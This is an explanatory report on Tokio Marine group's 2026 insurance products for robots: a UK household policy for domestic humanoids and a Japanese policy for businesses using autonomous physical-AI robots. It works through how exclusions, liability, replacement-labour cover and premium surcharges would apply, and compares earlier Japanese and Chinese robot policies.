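# Tokio Marine's insurance for humanoid robots

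## What Tokio Marine launched, and how insurance for a machine works

In late October 2026, two insurance companies in the Japanese group Tokio Marine launched cover for robots. London-based Tokio Marine HCC International (TMHCCI) and the British broker Adrian Flux offered a household policy for people who keep a humanoid robot at home. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually a torso and arms on legs or a wheeled base. Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire Insurance, the group's non-life insurer in Japan, announced a policy for businesses whose AI-controlled robots move around on their own.

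These are separate products with different insurers and customers, but they are easy to confuse. The trade press reported the UK launch on 29 October. The headline of O'Hanlon (2026), *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*, named only the group, but the article's summary named the actual partners, who call the policy the UK's first household insurance for a domestic humanoid. The same morning, Simms (2026), in *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*, reported the bigger claim that this is the world's first policy to protect the home as well as the robot. That claim depends on the home cover, because a Chinese insurer had been selling cover for humanoid robots since 2025.

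News of the Japanese policy had appeared two days earlier. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) and 이's *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장* (2026) both gave November as the start of sales. 이's report, in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, credited the Asahi Shimbun and other Japanese media. By 28 November, Ziegler's *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein* (2026), on a German-language news site, described the policy as available.

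### One group, two insurers

Both companies belong to Tokio Marine Holdings. The World Economic Forum's *Tokio Marine Holdings*, an undated profile, lists 249 subsidiaries and 32 affiliates in 38 countries and regions, so the name "Tokio Marine" alone does little to identify a specific company.

The parent is linked to the UK policy through Tokio Marine HCC, a specialty insurance group with headquarters in Houston and offices in Britain and continental Europe. "Tokio Marine HCC" is a marketing name for a set of affiliated companies, according to a June notice (Tokio Marine HCC, 2025). The group's international arm, TMHCCI, has a division in the London market, the cluster of insurers and brokers in the City of London that takes on large or unusual risks. Intelligent Insurer's *Tokio Marine bolsters London market division with Optalitix partnership* (2025) reports TMHCCI's purchase of new underwriting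 and pricing systems for that division.

Tokio Marine & Nichido is a mass-market insurer by comparison. In its slide deck on delivery robots, *自動配送ロボットの安心・安全な普及に向けて* (2023), the company reported that it had about 15 million customers, counting people and businesses, and about 50,000 sales agencies, and that it handled more than two million accidents a year. The deck shows that the company was already working on robot cover in early 2023. However, the company said that parts of the material were still under consideration and that it would discuss actual cover with each customer individually, which falls short of offering a dedicated policy.

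Tokio Marine HCC launched the UK policy before nearly all of its potential customers had a robot to insure. Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) noted that American buyers can pre-order early consumer models for around $20,000, and that the industry expects domestic robots to reach British homes from 2027.

### Who does what in a policy

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a premium, the price of cover for a stated period, and the insurer (or underwriter) carries the risk and pays the claims. A broker arranges and sells the policy but does not carry the risk. In the UK launch, according to Beinsure, Adrian Flux offers the cover through its home insurance and TMHCCI underwrites it. If a robot breaks a visitor's wrist and the owner is liable, TMHCCI pays the claim. Adrian Flux also sells other niche cover. Its *3D Printed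 Home Insurance* advertises another UK first, for 3D-printed houses.

The visitor with the broken wrist is a third party. He did not sign the policy and may not know it exists, but much of it concerns what the owner may owe him.

Suppose, for example, that a washing machine's hose bursts in an upstairs flat. The water ruins the £500 machine and £2,000 of the owner's kitchen floor, then comes through the ceiling of the flat below and does £6,000 of damage there.

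First-party cover pays for the owner's own losses, in this case the damage to the machine and the floor. It pays whether or not anybody was to blame, as long as the policy includes that kind of accident. The owner usually pays a fixed first amount of each claim, called the excess (or deductible in the US). With an excess of £250, the insurer pays £2,250 of the £2,500.

The neighbour's ceiling falls under liability cover, which pays only what the owner legally owes to someone else. If the owner had watched the hose drip for weeks and done nothing, she probably owes the neighbour the cost of the repair. If the hose burst without warning, she may owe nothing, and the neighbour has to turn to his own insurer. Liability can be hard to establish when the harm is done by a machine that moves by itself.

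A limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the owner's liability limit were £5,000, she would have to pay the last £1,000 for the ceiling herself. Real household liability limits are far higher, because the policy also has to cover injuries, and a serious injury can cost more than the whole building.

Policies also contain exclusions, clauses that remove a named cause or kind of loss from the cover. Household policies commonly exclude wear and slow leaks, so the owner who ignored the drip, and is liable to her neighbour as a result, may also have no cover for her own floor.

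If the hose was defective when it left the factory, the insurer can pay the claim and then recover the money from the manufacturer, a process called subrogation that happens out of the policyholder's sight. The insurer relies on product liability, which is the legal responsibility of a maker or importer for harm caused by a defective product.

Most of this applies to a robot as well as a washing machine. The UK policy combines first-party cover for the robot and the home with liability cover for the owner, and includes help with recovering or safely disabling a malfunctioning robot. The Japanese policy also covers repairs and liability, along with the cost of replacement workers or a hired robot while the machine is out of action.

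### Why existing policies might not do

Robots may need their own policy because existing insurance does not always cover the damage they cause. Andrew Hill, who leads cyber product development at the broker WTW, explained why in an interview with Garlick, in *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*. Many existing policies don't distinguish between losses caused by a person and losses caused by an autonomous machine, so they would pay for either. But some wordings assume a human acted, and exclusions can leave a gap between two policies that each seem adequate. In Hill's example, a cyber attack makes a robot damage property. The property policy may exclude cyber attacks and the cyber policy may exclude property damage, in which case neither would pay.

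Garlick concludes that robots do not necessarily need a new insurance product, and that brokers should work out which of a client's existing policies, if any, would cover each possible loss. In *Insuring physical AI*, Madhok similarly expects most incidents to trigger traditional policies, even as the boundaries between those policies blur. The two opinions are not independent, since Madhok is an analyst at WTW's research network. Their approach seems right for a company with half a dozen policies and a broker to read them. But a household usually has one home policy and no one to check it for gaps, so a policy that names the robot is useful because it establishes before an accident what is covered.

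### Humanoid robots and physical AI

Tokio Marine's two policies use different criteria for which robots they cover. The UK policy's scope depends on the robot's shape and where it is kept. The Japanese policy covers "physical AI" robots that can move autonomously, whatever their shape.

Physical AI means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. In *Humanoid Robots Attracting Attention with Advances in Physical AI*, a paper from the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, Tanabe (2025) stresses that such systems perform tasks flexibly while interacting directly with their surroundings. She sorts the uses into four groups: mobility, industry, service and life support, and humanoid or general-purpose machines. Humanoids are thus one branch of physical AI, as are driverless cars. Not every humanoid uses physical AI, however, since one that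 only replays a fixed dance routine lacks this flexibility.

Tanabe also explains that because buildings, stairs and tools are designed for people, a humanoid robot can use them without costly alterations. For an insurer, this also means that the robot will be in the same places as people.

The definition of a humanoid robot is not fully settled. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (IEEE, 2025) has a whole chapter on classification. Sales figures also differ widely. Beinsure put worldwide shipments at just over 19,100 in the first half of 2026, while Garlick cited a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 deliveries from China alone in the same period. Differences over which machines qualify may explain part of the gap. To estimate accidents per thousand robots, an insurer would first need to know how many robots there are.

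### What separates a humanoid from a factory arm

Insurers have covered industrial robots for decades, but little of that experience transfers to humanoids. A typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence, where it repeats a programmed movement.

Much of the safety comes from the fence, which keeps people out while the arm moves, so the danger arises when someone has a reason to go in. Madhok cites US workplace data showing 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, which caused 93 injuries, including finger amputations and fractures. Madhok also cites guidance from the American workplace safety regulator that accidents often happen during programming, testing or maintenance. Those are small numbers for eight years, but they come from workplaces, so they don't show how often a robot will hurt someone in a kitchen with children and a dog.

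The setting also affects who gets hurt, and therefore which policy applies. An injured factory worker normally claims under the employer's insurance for staff. At home, the injured person may be a guest or delivery driver with a claim against the householder. Location matters even among robots that mix with people. Lisay (2026), in *Zurich, YAS launch embedded robotics insurance in Hong Kong*, reported that Zurich and YAS built their venture around the difference between a robot steering past shoppers in a mall and one working beside heavy machinery on a building site. Insurers also cannot rely much on safety regulation yet, at least in the United States, where regulators wrote the existing rules with robot vacuum cleaners and mechanical arms in mind, according to AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*.

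Two-legged robots can also fall when they lose power. When an operator cuts the power to a bolted arm, its base stays where it is, which is why industrial machines have a big red stop button. A two-legged robot needs power to keep correcting its balance, so if someone switches it off or its battery fails, it may fall on whoever is next to it. Madhok points to draft international safety guidance that would require a fail-safe to keep a 100 kg robot from toppling onto someone in a power cut. Switching off such a robot is therefore not automatically safe, and stopping one that has malfunctioned can require someone who knows how. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base is much less likely to fall, so two robots that look alike from the waist up can pose quite different risks.

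Software is a subtler difference. An engineer can list every movement in an arm's fixed program and put the fence beyond the longest one. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* says physical AI "doesn't follow a script." Models that developers have trained on data turn sensor readings into actions as conditions change. A maker can test such a robot for thousands of hours without seeing how it reacts when a toddler runs at it with a balloon. An accident can therefore happen even when no part is broken and the owner has made no mistake. Policy wordings of the kind Hill worries about, which require a human being to be responsible for the act, could then leave a policyholder without cover.

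The software also changes. A washing machine only wears a little in the months after its owner buys it, but a robot may have several updates in that time, any of which could make it safer or more dangerous than the machine the insurer agreed to cover.

Updates matter even more across a whole fleet. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 machines, each with a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a £5,000 loss. If the losses are independent, as burst hoses mostly are, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totalling about £500,000, and will almost always see between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that the only danger is a bad update that reaches every machine at once and causes the same loss in each, again with a 1 in 100 chance per year. The long-run average is still 100 claims a year, but on average 99 years in every 100 will have no claims and one will have 10,000, costing £50 million.

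Insurers call this accumulation. Madhok lists several ways it could happen with robots, including a faulty update, a cloud outage and a security hole in a widely used platform, but calls these scenarios speculative. Driverless cars offer a mild precedent. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis after reports that some had driven into closed motorway construction zones, though the reports included no injuries. An insurer with a few dozen household robots on its books faces little risk from this yet, but its exposure grows with each robot it adds that runs the same software.

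## The UK household policy for humanoid robots

The UK policy has four parts. It covers theft of the robot or damage to it, sudden damage the robot does to the home or belongings, and the owner's personal liability if the robot injures someone or damages their property. It also provides what Simms describes as emergency recovery or safe disablement after a sudden or unforeseen malfunction.

Tokio Marine HCC International and Adrian Flux do not appear to have published the policy wording, so most of the terms that would decide a claim are unknown, including the limits, the excess, the price and which robots qualify. Also unknown is whether the policy excludes hacking, software faults, modifications by the owner or business use. A hacker, a bad update or a careless set-up could each cause a robot to break a vase. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026),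 Yoav Levy, who runs the monitoring company Upstream, says each cause can point to a different party and possibly a different policy.

The closest comparison is an ordinary home policy from the same two companies. Adrian Flux's *Home Insurance* (2020) contains the full wording of the policy, with Tokio Marine HCC as the insurer. The terms may have changed since, and other insurers' terms differ, but it shows how a policy written before household humanoids would probably treat one.

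### Theft of the robot, and damage to it

Ordinary home insurance covers theft fairly well. The 2020 wording covers household contents against theft with an excess of £100, and its definition of contents does not obviously exclude a robot. It excludes power-assisted vehicles other than wheelchairs and gardening equipment. A humanoid with legs would hardly count as a vehicle, but an insurer might argue that one that carries laundry on a wheeled base does. The wording also caps cover for theft from a garage or outbuilding at £5,000, which could limit the payout for a robot stolen while charging in the garage.

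The contents limit is a bigger problem, because a robot may push the total value of a household's belongings over the limit it chose. A $20,000 robot alone fits within the usual limits. Allianz's UK contents cover, for example, ranged from £50,000 at its lowest level to £150,000 at its highest, according to FF News. But suppose a couple insure their £30,000 of contents for exactly that amount, then buy a £15,000 robot without telling the insurer. Their limit now covers two-thirds of what they own, so under the 2020 wording the insurer would pay only two-thirds of any contents claim, even one for a stolen laptop. The wording allows for new purchases only up to £3,000, and only if the owner reports them within 21 days and pays the extra premium.

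Basic contents cover pays only for listed events such as fire, flood and storm, so a household needs the accidental-damage option, which has a £150 excess, to claim for a robot that falls downstairs. The option excludes faulty design, workmanship and materials, as well as any use that goes against the manufacturer's instructions. It also excludes damage to a powered machine that arises directly from using it as a tool, which could apply to almost any chore a humanoid does. The whole policy excludes wear and tear and mechanical or electrical breakdown.

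A contents policy from Thistle Insurance Services also excludes wear and faulty design from its definition of accidental damage. Ordinary insurance would therefore probably replace a robot that burned in a house fire, but not one that fell because of a design fault.

The new policy explicitly covers damage to the robot, so it should at least pay when somebody trips over the robot and breaks it. It is less clear whether the policy also pays when the problem is a fault in the robot itself, which may be more common with a new kind of machine.

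### Damage to the home

The 2020 wording covers accidental damage to televisions and computers as standard, which would be relevant if the robot knocked over the television. A 2017 Lloyds Bank home policy did much the same, giving the example of a TV falling off its wall mount. Accidental damage to a carpet is usually covered only with the accidental-damage option, so a household with that option might reasonably expect to claim if its robot spilled paint on the carpet.

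The 2020 wording's cyber exclusion removes cover for any loss, damage or liability that results, deliberately or accidentally, from using software or being unable to use it. A humanoid robot needs software to move, so on a literal reading the exclusion applies to nearly everything it does, although it was presumably meant for crashed computers and viruses.

The exclusion has an exception for physical damage from fire, explosion, escaping water or theft. The insurer would still pay for a floor soaked because the robot pulled the hose off the washing machine, subject to the other terms, but could refuse if the robot spilled a bucket of water on the same floor. This distinction is odd, and an owner could dispute it, since UK consumer law interprets ambiguous terms in the customer's favour. The owner might well win, but clearer wording would have avoided the dispute.

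PYMNTS wrote that standard property and liability policies don't usually cover the risks of humanoid robots, which is too sweeping for theft or a house fire but closer to the truth for an ordinary spill or breakage. The lack of cover for such accidents is the best reason for a separate robot policy, provided the new wording overrides the cyber exclusion. Beinsure reported that the robot cover comes through Adrian Flux's home insurance, so if the home policy's general exclusions still applied, the robot cover could pay for very little.

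The new policy covers only sudden damage to the home. If a robot wore a track in the carpet by walking the same route every day for a year, its owner would probably have to pay for a new carpet, as they would if a person or a dog had caused the wear.

### Injuries and other people's property

Under the 2020 wording, the insurer pays up to £2 million for any one personal liability event, plus legal costs it has agreed to. The policy excludes liability for vehicles, drones and dangerous animals, among other things, but not for ordinary pets, so the insurer pays if the family dog knocks a visitor down the front steps and the owner is legally responsible.

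A robot that did the same could reasonably be treated the same way if the cyber exclusion didn't also apply to liability. The exception doesn't help here, because it restores cover only for physical loss or damage. Even if a robot set fire to the kitchen and a guest was burned, the owner could have to pay the guest's compensation herself. The new policy lists liability for injuries in its cover, which may be its most valuable part.

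The people who live with a household robot are the most exposed to injury from it. The 2020 liability cover excludes injuries to the policyholder and to relatives who normally live in the home, though it has a separate section for domestic employees, with a limit of £5 million. Simms reports that the robot policy covers the owner if the machine "injures someone", but it is unclear whether this includes the owner's family. If the policy follows the usual exclusion, its liability section would cover injuries to a visiting child but not to a child who lives in the home.

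### Recovery after a malfunction

Some home policies already include emergency help. AXA's *Home Insurance* (2025) comes with a helpline that can send a contractor to deal with burst pipes, blocked drains, electrical faults or wasps' nests. These contractors are unlikely to know how to handle a humanoid robot that has frozen halfway up the stairs and may fall if they switch it off.

Recovery and safe disablement are the parts of the robot policy that overlap least with ordinary insurance. They are also the hardest to deliver, because someone who understands that particular machine has to come out, and Britain cannot have many such people before the robots arrive. The reports of the launch don't name a contractor or give a response time.

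This part of the policy may also be narrower than it sounds. Beinsure lists malfunctions among the covered risks, but Beinsure and Simms both describe the benefit as recovering or disabling the robot, and neither mentions repairs. After a breakdown, the insurer might pay to make the robot safe but leave the owner to rely on the manufacturer's warranty to get it working again.

### One dropped pan

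A single accident can involve all four parts of the policy. Suppose a robot drops a pan of hot oil while lifting it off the hob. The pan scorches the worktop, the oil burns a dinner guest, and the robot's hand hits the edge of the counter and breaks. If the worktop costs £800 to replace, the hand costs £3,000 to repair and the guest is entitled to £5,000, the total is £8,800.

The ordinary home policy could pay none of it. A fitted worktop counts as part of the building, and the 2020 wording covers buildings against fire but excludes scorching, singeing and melting. The accidental-damage option doesn't help, because it leaves out anything excluded from the fire cover. The worktop claim therefore fails even without the cyber exclusion. The broken hand falls under the exclusion for powered machines that people use as tools. Personal liability would normally cover the guest's £5,000, but the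 insurer could object that software was controlling the hand that dropped the pan.

Under the robot policy, the worktop damage seems to count as sudden damage to the home, so the insurer should pay the £800 less any excess, unless the new wording has its own scorching exclusion. Personal liability covers the guest's £5,000 only if the owner is legally responsible, and she may not be responsible just because she owns the robot.

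Whether the insurer pays for the hand depends on what happened first. If the robot dropped the pan because the handle was greasy and then struck the counter, the broken hand is accidental damage and the insurer should pay. If the pan fell because a worn part in a finger gave way, the insurer could call the finger a breakdown and pay only for what the impact broke, or refuse the whole £3,000. Someone would have to examine the hand, and probably the robot's own records of the moment it let go, to establish the cause.

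Meanwhile the robot is still standing at a lit hob with one working hand. The owner can call for emergency help if it has malfunctioned, but she may not be entitled to help if it merely dropped a greasy pan, and she is unlikely to know which happened.

### A policy ahead of its product

The industry expects household humanoids in the UK only from 2027, so judging by the launch coverage, no such accident has happened in a British kitchen yet. The US market is only slightly further along, and the model with a published consumer price is NEO, from 1X Technologies.

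Accounts differ on whether NEO has reached its buyers. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, a consumer guide updated on 24 October, described it as shipping to US homes for $20,000 or $499 a month. Two weeks earlier, Mchunu (2026), in the blog post *1X NEO Review (2026)*, had described it as available for pre-order. Beinsure still referred to pre-orders in November. All three could be right if 1X has begun deliveries but most customers are still waiting, though neither the guide nor the blog post is strong evidence that deliveries have begun.

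NEO is light for its size. Mchunu lists the maker's figures as 1.68 metres tall and about 30 kg, with a soft body, a battery life of around four hours and arms that can each handle about 8 kg, well over the weight of a full saucepan. The specifications also list 22 separately powered movements for each hand, so a broken hand may be expensive to repair.

Hale also warns of a "teleoperation catch". Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, so a buyer may be getting some human labour along with the AI. This gives insurers another possible cause to consider after an accident. If a remote worker was controlling the arm when the pan fell, their employer might be at fault. The robot's cameras may also let the operator, a stranger, see inside the home, and none of the policy's four parts obviously covers a loss of privacy.

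At $499 a month, rent takes a little over 40 months to reach the $20,000 purchase price, so many households may prefer to rent. A renter still needs liability cover, but someone else would own the robot, and the rental agreement would determine who pays if it breaks. The firms have not said publicly whether their policy covers rented robots.

Demand may also come later than expected. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Don't Order Your Humanoid Robot Servant Just Yet* argued that humanoids would not be ready for many jobs or household tasks any time soon, despite investors' enthusiasm for machines such as Tesla's Optimus. Dedezade (2026), in *By 2030, robots won't just clean your floors*, was more hopeful about home robots in general but still told readers not to expect a flawless mechanical butler yet. Owners might need insurance more if their robots are clumsy, but fewer people will buy such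 robots.

Adrian Flux gives preparation as its reason for launching the policy in October 2026. Simms quotes the broker as wanting to work with TMHCCI "to provide clarity on who is responsible" as robots start to arrive in people's homes. That aim is sensible because the older home wording fits robots badly. It also costs little to pursue. Tokio Marine HCC already underwrites home insurance through more than one broker, so it has household wordings and claims handlers in place, and with so few customers the policy will produce almost no claims.

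The other explanation is publicity. At the launch, the firms claimed that the policy was the first of its kind in the UK and the first in the world to cover the home as well as the robot. Insurance Times reported that Adrian Flux made a similar claim when it launched a driverless car policy in 2016, calling it the first in the UK and perhaps the world, and that its general manager spoke of bringing clarity to the debate over "who is liable?"

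A specialist broker has good reason to want both early customers and publicity, but publicity explains the date better. The companies could have prepared the wording quietly and launched it when the first robots went on sale in Britain. The public also cannot read the terms, which is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of clarity. In 2016, IEEE Spectrum's *Brits Can Now Insure Their Driverless Cars* at least mentioned specific risks, including software faults, satellite outages and hacking. A robot buyer would want to know about software faults and hacking first.

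## The Japanese policy for businesses that use AI robots

Tokio Marine & Nichido's policy covers repairs and liability, and also pays to get the robot's work done while the machine is out of action. The UK household policy does not seem to have this last benefit. It matters more to a hospital, which may have planned its shifts around the robot, than to a family that can fold its own laundry for a fortnight.

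PYMNTS provides the most detailed description of the terms and reports that the insurer aims to make adopting robots less of a burden for companies. The policy wording does not appear to be public, so the limits, excess and exclusions are unknown, as they are for the UK policy.

### Which robots qualify

The policy covers only physical AI robots that move autonomously. A wheeled hospital robot that finds its own way around beds and visitors should qualify. An AI-controlled arm bolted to a workbench would not, because it stays in place. An older factory cart that follows a magnetic strip on the floor moves by itself, but it probably would not count as physical AI.

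Walking humanoids should qualify too, though it is unclear whether the policy names them. Tanabe counts them as physical AI. In its *AIロボティクス戦略* (AI Robotics Strategy, 2026), the Japanese government similarly includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled machines among the "multi-purpose robots" it wants to promote. Neither definition binds insurers, so Tokio Marine & Nichido could exclude machines that fall over when they lose power, or charge more for them, and still describe the policy as cover for physical AI. A company that plans to buy a humanoid would be wise to ask for written confirmation that the model qualifies.

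### Repairs and injuries

The company already insures drones. Its *ドローン保険 重要事項説明書*, a summary of key terms for drone owners, describes a policy that pays for damage to the drone from a sudden and unforeseen accident, and for compensation the owner legally owes as a result of owning, using or managing the drone. The robot policy may be worded differently, but its repair and liability cover follows the same pattern.

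AI makes both parts harder to apply. A robot that drives off a loading dock has plainly had a sudden accident. But if a bad update leaves a robot unable to recognise lift doors, no part is broken, and an insurer could say there is nothing to repair. The repair cover is described as applying to damage to the robot, which suggests that a pure software fault might not count.

The accounts of the liability cover also differ slightly. 이 describes compensation for harm to others from a malfunction, while PYMNTS refers only to third-party injury and property damage. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot rounds a corner at its normal speed and knocks over a patient on crutches. Its motors and sensors may all have been working, and its software may have chosen a sensible route given what it could detect. If the policy required a malfunction, the hospital might have to show that one occurred before the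 insurer would pay. Under wording like the drone policy's, it would only have to show that it owed the patient compensation for an accident involving the robot.

Liability cover usually uses the broader wording, so "malfunction" is probably a reporter's shorthand rather than a condition of the policy. The policy is still worth checking, because AI robots are unusually likely to cause accidents without breaking down. The hospital's own staff would normally claim under workers' compensation instead.

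### Replacement workers and substitute robots

The following example uses invented figures to show how the cover for a replacement worker or a rented robot might work.

A hospital's robot carries medicines and linen to the wards for eight hours a day. A porter backs a bed into it, breaking a wheel and a sensor. The repair costs ¥600,000 and takes ten days.

The hospital first has to show that the policy covers whatever stopped the robot. A collision should qualify, but the software fault with the lift doors might not.

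The hospital then needs another way to move the linen. A temporary worker at ¥1,500 an hour costs ¥12,000 a day, or ¥120,000 for the ten days. Renting a similar robot costs ¥15,000 a day, plus ¥50,000 for a technician to deliver it and set it up for the building, for a ten-day total of ¥200,000. The hospital hires the worker and sends the insurer the wage and repair bills. With no excess or other deduction, the insurer would pay ¥720,000.

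Insurers often reduce payouts under this kind of cover, for example by paying nothing for the first few days and setting a daily limit after that. With a three-day wait and a limit of ¥10,000 a day, the hospital would get back ¥70,000 of the ¥120,000 in wages. Tokio Marine & Nichido's waiting period and daily limit, if any, are unknown.

The choice between a worker and a robot depends partly on how many hours a day the original machine worked. If it worked 20 hours, replacing it with people would cost ¥30,000 a day, or ¥300,000 in all, even without higher pay for nights, so the rented robot would be cheaper. Long hours may be common, because physical AI is economically attractive partly for its ability to work at night and on holidays (新家, 2026, *【1分解説】フィジカル AI とは？*).

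A company that bought a robot because it could not hire anyone may also struggle to find a worker for ten days at short notice. Overtime for existing staff might be more realistic, but it is unclear whether the insurer would pay for it. If the nurses carry the linen during their normal hours, the hospital has no extra wages to claim, even though its patients get less of the nurses' time. Renting a robot avoids the staffing problem if a supplier has a suitable one and can get it working long before the ten days are up.

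### Why this is different from insuring lost profit

Ordinary business interruption insurance generally pays the revenue a company loses after insured damage, such as a fire, minus the costs the company no longer has to pay. It often also covers extra spending, such as renting temporary premises, but usually only up to the loss of income that the spending prevents.

The hospital in the example may not have lost any income, because patients still arrived and doctors still treated them. It would therefore have little to claim under a policy that covers lost profit, even though it had to pay ¥120,000 for someone to carry the linen. Replacement-labour insurance covers this kind of loss, and the claim is easier to calculate. The hospital needs a few invoices, while a claim for lost profit may require accountants to estimate how much profit it would have made without the accident.

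A factory, by contrast, can lose more from reduced output than it spends on replacement labor. Suppose its robot feeds parts to a production line that earns ¥400,000 a day after deducting the costs that stop when the line stops. If a worker can do the same job by hand at half the speed, the factory loses ¥2 million over ten days on top of the ¥120,000 in wages. The robot policy, as PYMNTS describes it, would pay the wages but not the ¥2 million. If the parts are too heavy for anyone to lift and no substitute robot is available, the factory loses ¥4 million over the ten days and has no replacement costs to claim.

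Such a factory would still need business interruption insurance, and it would have to check that the policy covers the breakdown of a single robot and not only a fire that destroys the building. Replacement-labour cover is most useful for robot jobs that a person can do reasonably well, such as deliveries, cleaning or patrols.

### What the 20% surcharge means

PYMNTS reports that premiums will be about 20% above "conventional industrial coverage". It is unclear what that coverage is, so the surcharge may not be as modest as it sounds for a machine with almost no claims history. The baseline could be a policy for a factory robot behind a fence, a general policy for movable equipment, or separate property and liability policies added together.

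The comparison depends heavily on whether the conventional policy already covers replacement labour. Suppose that policy costs ¥100,000 a year and the robot policy costs ¥120,000. If the conventional policy covers only repairs and liability, the extra ¥20,000 also buys the replacement-labour cover. A robot with a 1 in 10 chance each year of an outage like the hospital's would cost the insurer an average of ¥12,000 a year in replacement wages, leaving at most ¥8,000 of the surcharge for the AI. If the conventional policy already included replacement labour, the whole ¥20,000 could be for the AI.

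The 20% could also refer to either the premium or the rate. Insurers often charge for equipment as a percentage of its value. At 1%, a ¥10 million machine costs ¥100,000 a year to insure, and a rate 20% higher would raise that to ¥120,000. But if the AI robot costs ¥20 million, the same 1.2% rate produces a premium of ¥240,000, more than twice the original ¥100,000. The period covered also matters, since at least one Chinese insurer sells humanoid cover by the day.

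The 20% surcharge does not show how much more damage the insurer expects AI robots to cause, because part of any premium pays for administration and profit. If that part is ¥40,000 of the original ¥100,000 and stays the same, the amount available for claims rises from ¥60,000 to ¥80,000, an increase of a third. The insurer could also keep the price down by setting low limits on payouts, so the AI policy might cost 20% more than the conventional policy but provide less protection.

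The insurer most likely started from an existing machinery policy and added a round percentage for the extra benefits and the uncertainty. There cannot have been enough accidents involving these robots to calculate a figure as exact as 20%, and the word "about" suggests that nobody claimed to have done so. A customer would learn more from two quotes for the same robot with the same limits, one with the replacement-labour cover and one without.

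### Japan's labour shortage and its robot plans

Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and the government's strategy describes a structural labour shortage serious enough to threaten the survival of some businesses. 新家 lists jobs where a lack of workers is holding back growth, including sorting and moving goods, factory assembly, carrying building materials, inspecting infrastructure and care work.

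The Japanese government aims to put about 10 million AI robots to work in Japan by 2040, across 18 fields that include shipbuilding, farming, medicine, care and policing. Meeting this target would require an average of more than 700,000 new robots a year from the start of 2027. The government also expects the world market for multi-purpose robots to reach about ¥60 trillion by 2040 and wants Japanese firms to win ¥20 trillion of it.

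There are good reasons to doubt that Japan will succeed. The government acknowledges that its robot plans of 2015 and 2019 led to trials and some individual successes, but not to mass production and wide use. Japan has about 70% of the market for industrial robots, centred on car and semiconductor factories, but it has fallen behind in service robots. According to the government, manufacturers will not invest in mass production without more demand, and without mass production, prices stay too high for demand to grow. Insurance could help a little by making the cost of owning a robot more predictable, but it does not lower the robot's price.

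The plan starts with simpler work. Its eight priority tasks are indoor inspection, outdoor inspection, indoor transport, outdoor transport, cleaning, loading and unloading goods, handling objects, and processing such as welding or painting. The government chose them largely because patrolling and moving things are fairly achievable with current technology, and it leaves delicate finger work for later. Housework is outside the 18 fields, although the government expects robots to spread there eventually. On this timetable, insurers should be able to sell cover for hospital delivery robots well before cover for household robots.

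On 12 November, *介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」* (Sankei Shimbun, 2026) described human-shaped assistant robots as a way to make up for the care sector's severe lack of staff. Care may need replacement labour more than most sectors, because someone still has to look after the residents when a robot breaks. Humanoids are also difficult to insure in care, since a robot's fall that would bruise a warehouse worker could break an elderly resident's hip. The strategy also provides for fire services to test AI robots before wider deployment, and for Japan's armed forces to run their own trials.

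*Challenges in the Societal Implementation of Physical AI* (Tanabe, 2026) identifies safety, quality and the division of responsibility as the emerging bottleneck, and argues that technical progress alone will not lead to widespread use. The government also lists the division of responsibility as an unsolved problem, and 新家 adds malfunctions and cyber attacks. An insurance policy can let a hospital buy a robot before anyone has settled who is responsible for an accident, although the policy cannot settle that question itself.

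The government's one-page policy package links public support for robot buyers and makers to the new safety certification system, which could give insurers a common minimum standard for the machines they cover. As part of the same plan, the government is supporting a Japanese AI model for robots, with an open-source test version due around June 2027. This could increase insurers' risk, because if many manufacturers build on the model, a single flaw could cause claims from robots of different brands at the same time.

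### What other Japanese insurers sell

Aioi Nissay Dowa, a rival insurer, and the robot maker ZMP announced a Japanese policy for robots that travel by themselves more than three years before Tokio Marine & Nichido did (Aioi Nissay Dowa and ZMP, 2023, *「自動運転ロボット専用保険プラン」の販売を開始*). It went on sale in May 2023, a month after a change in Japanese road law.

Before the change, the law classed self-driving delivery robots with vehicles such as mopeds, so car insurance covered them during trials. The new law let remotely operated robots provide services on public roads and pavements under rules similar to those for pedestrians. Car insurance no longer fitted, so the robots needed their own cover. The two companies started working on this before the law took effect. Aioi Nissay Dowa announced in July 2022 that the plan was for businesses that use self-driving robots, so its customers are much like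 Tokio Marine & Nichido's.

Part of the replacement cover also has a precedent. Mitsui Sumitomo insures businesses' underwater drones under a group scheme, whose standard cover includes repairs and the cost of finding and recovering a lost drone. Its 2026 brochure lists the rental of a substitute drone as an optional extra, but the scheme does not seem to offer to pay for a diver instead.

The two rival products each cover only one kind of machine, delivery robots for one and underwater drones for the other. Tokio Marine & Nichido's policy covers physical AI robots more broadly and pays for either people or machines to take over the work. That combination seems to be new in Japan, but another insurer could copy it fairly easily because each part resembles cover that insurers already sell.

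Tokio Marine & Nichido may have an advantage in handling claims because its staff can get to a hospital quickly after an accident. In its 2023 slide deck on delivery robots, the company reported 240 accident-response locations across Japan. However, staff who know how to settle a car accident will not necessarily know why a robot drove into a patient.

Early demand is hard to judge because the insurer does not appear to have published sales figures. Few customers can have made a claim yet, since the policy has been on sale for only about a month.

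## China's earlier policies for humanoid robots

On 15 October 2025, a year before Tokio Marine's launches, China Pacific Insurance (CPIC) announced a policy for humanoid robots in commercial use. According to (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025), CPIC's Ningbo branch developed the policy, which covered production, sales, leasing and use, and businesses could buy it by the day, week or month. CPIC may have started selling it slightly earlier, since Leng's *机器人租赁火了 保险如何兜住商业化风险？* (2026), in *Securities Daily*, dates the launch to September.

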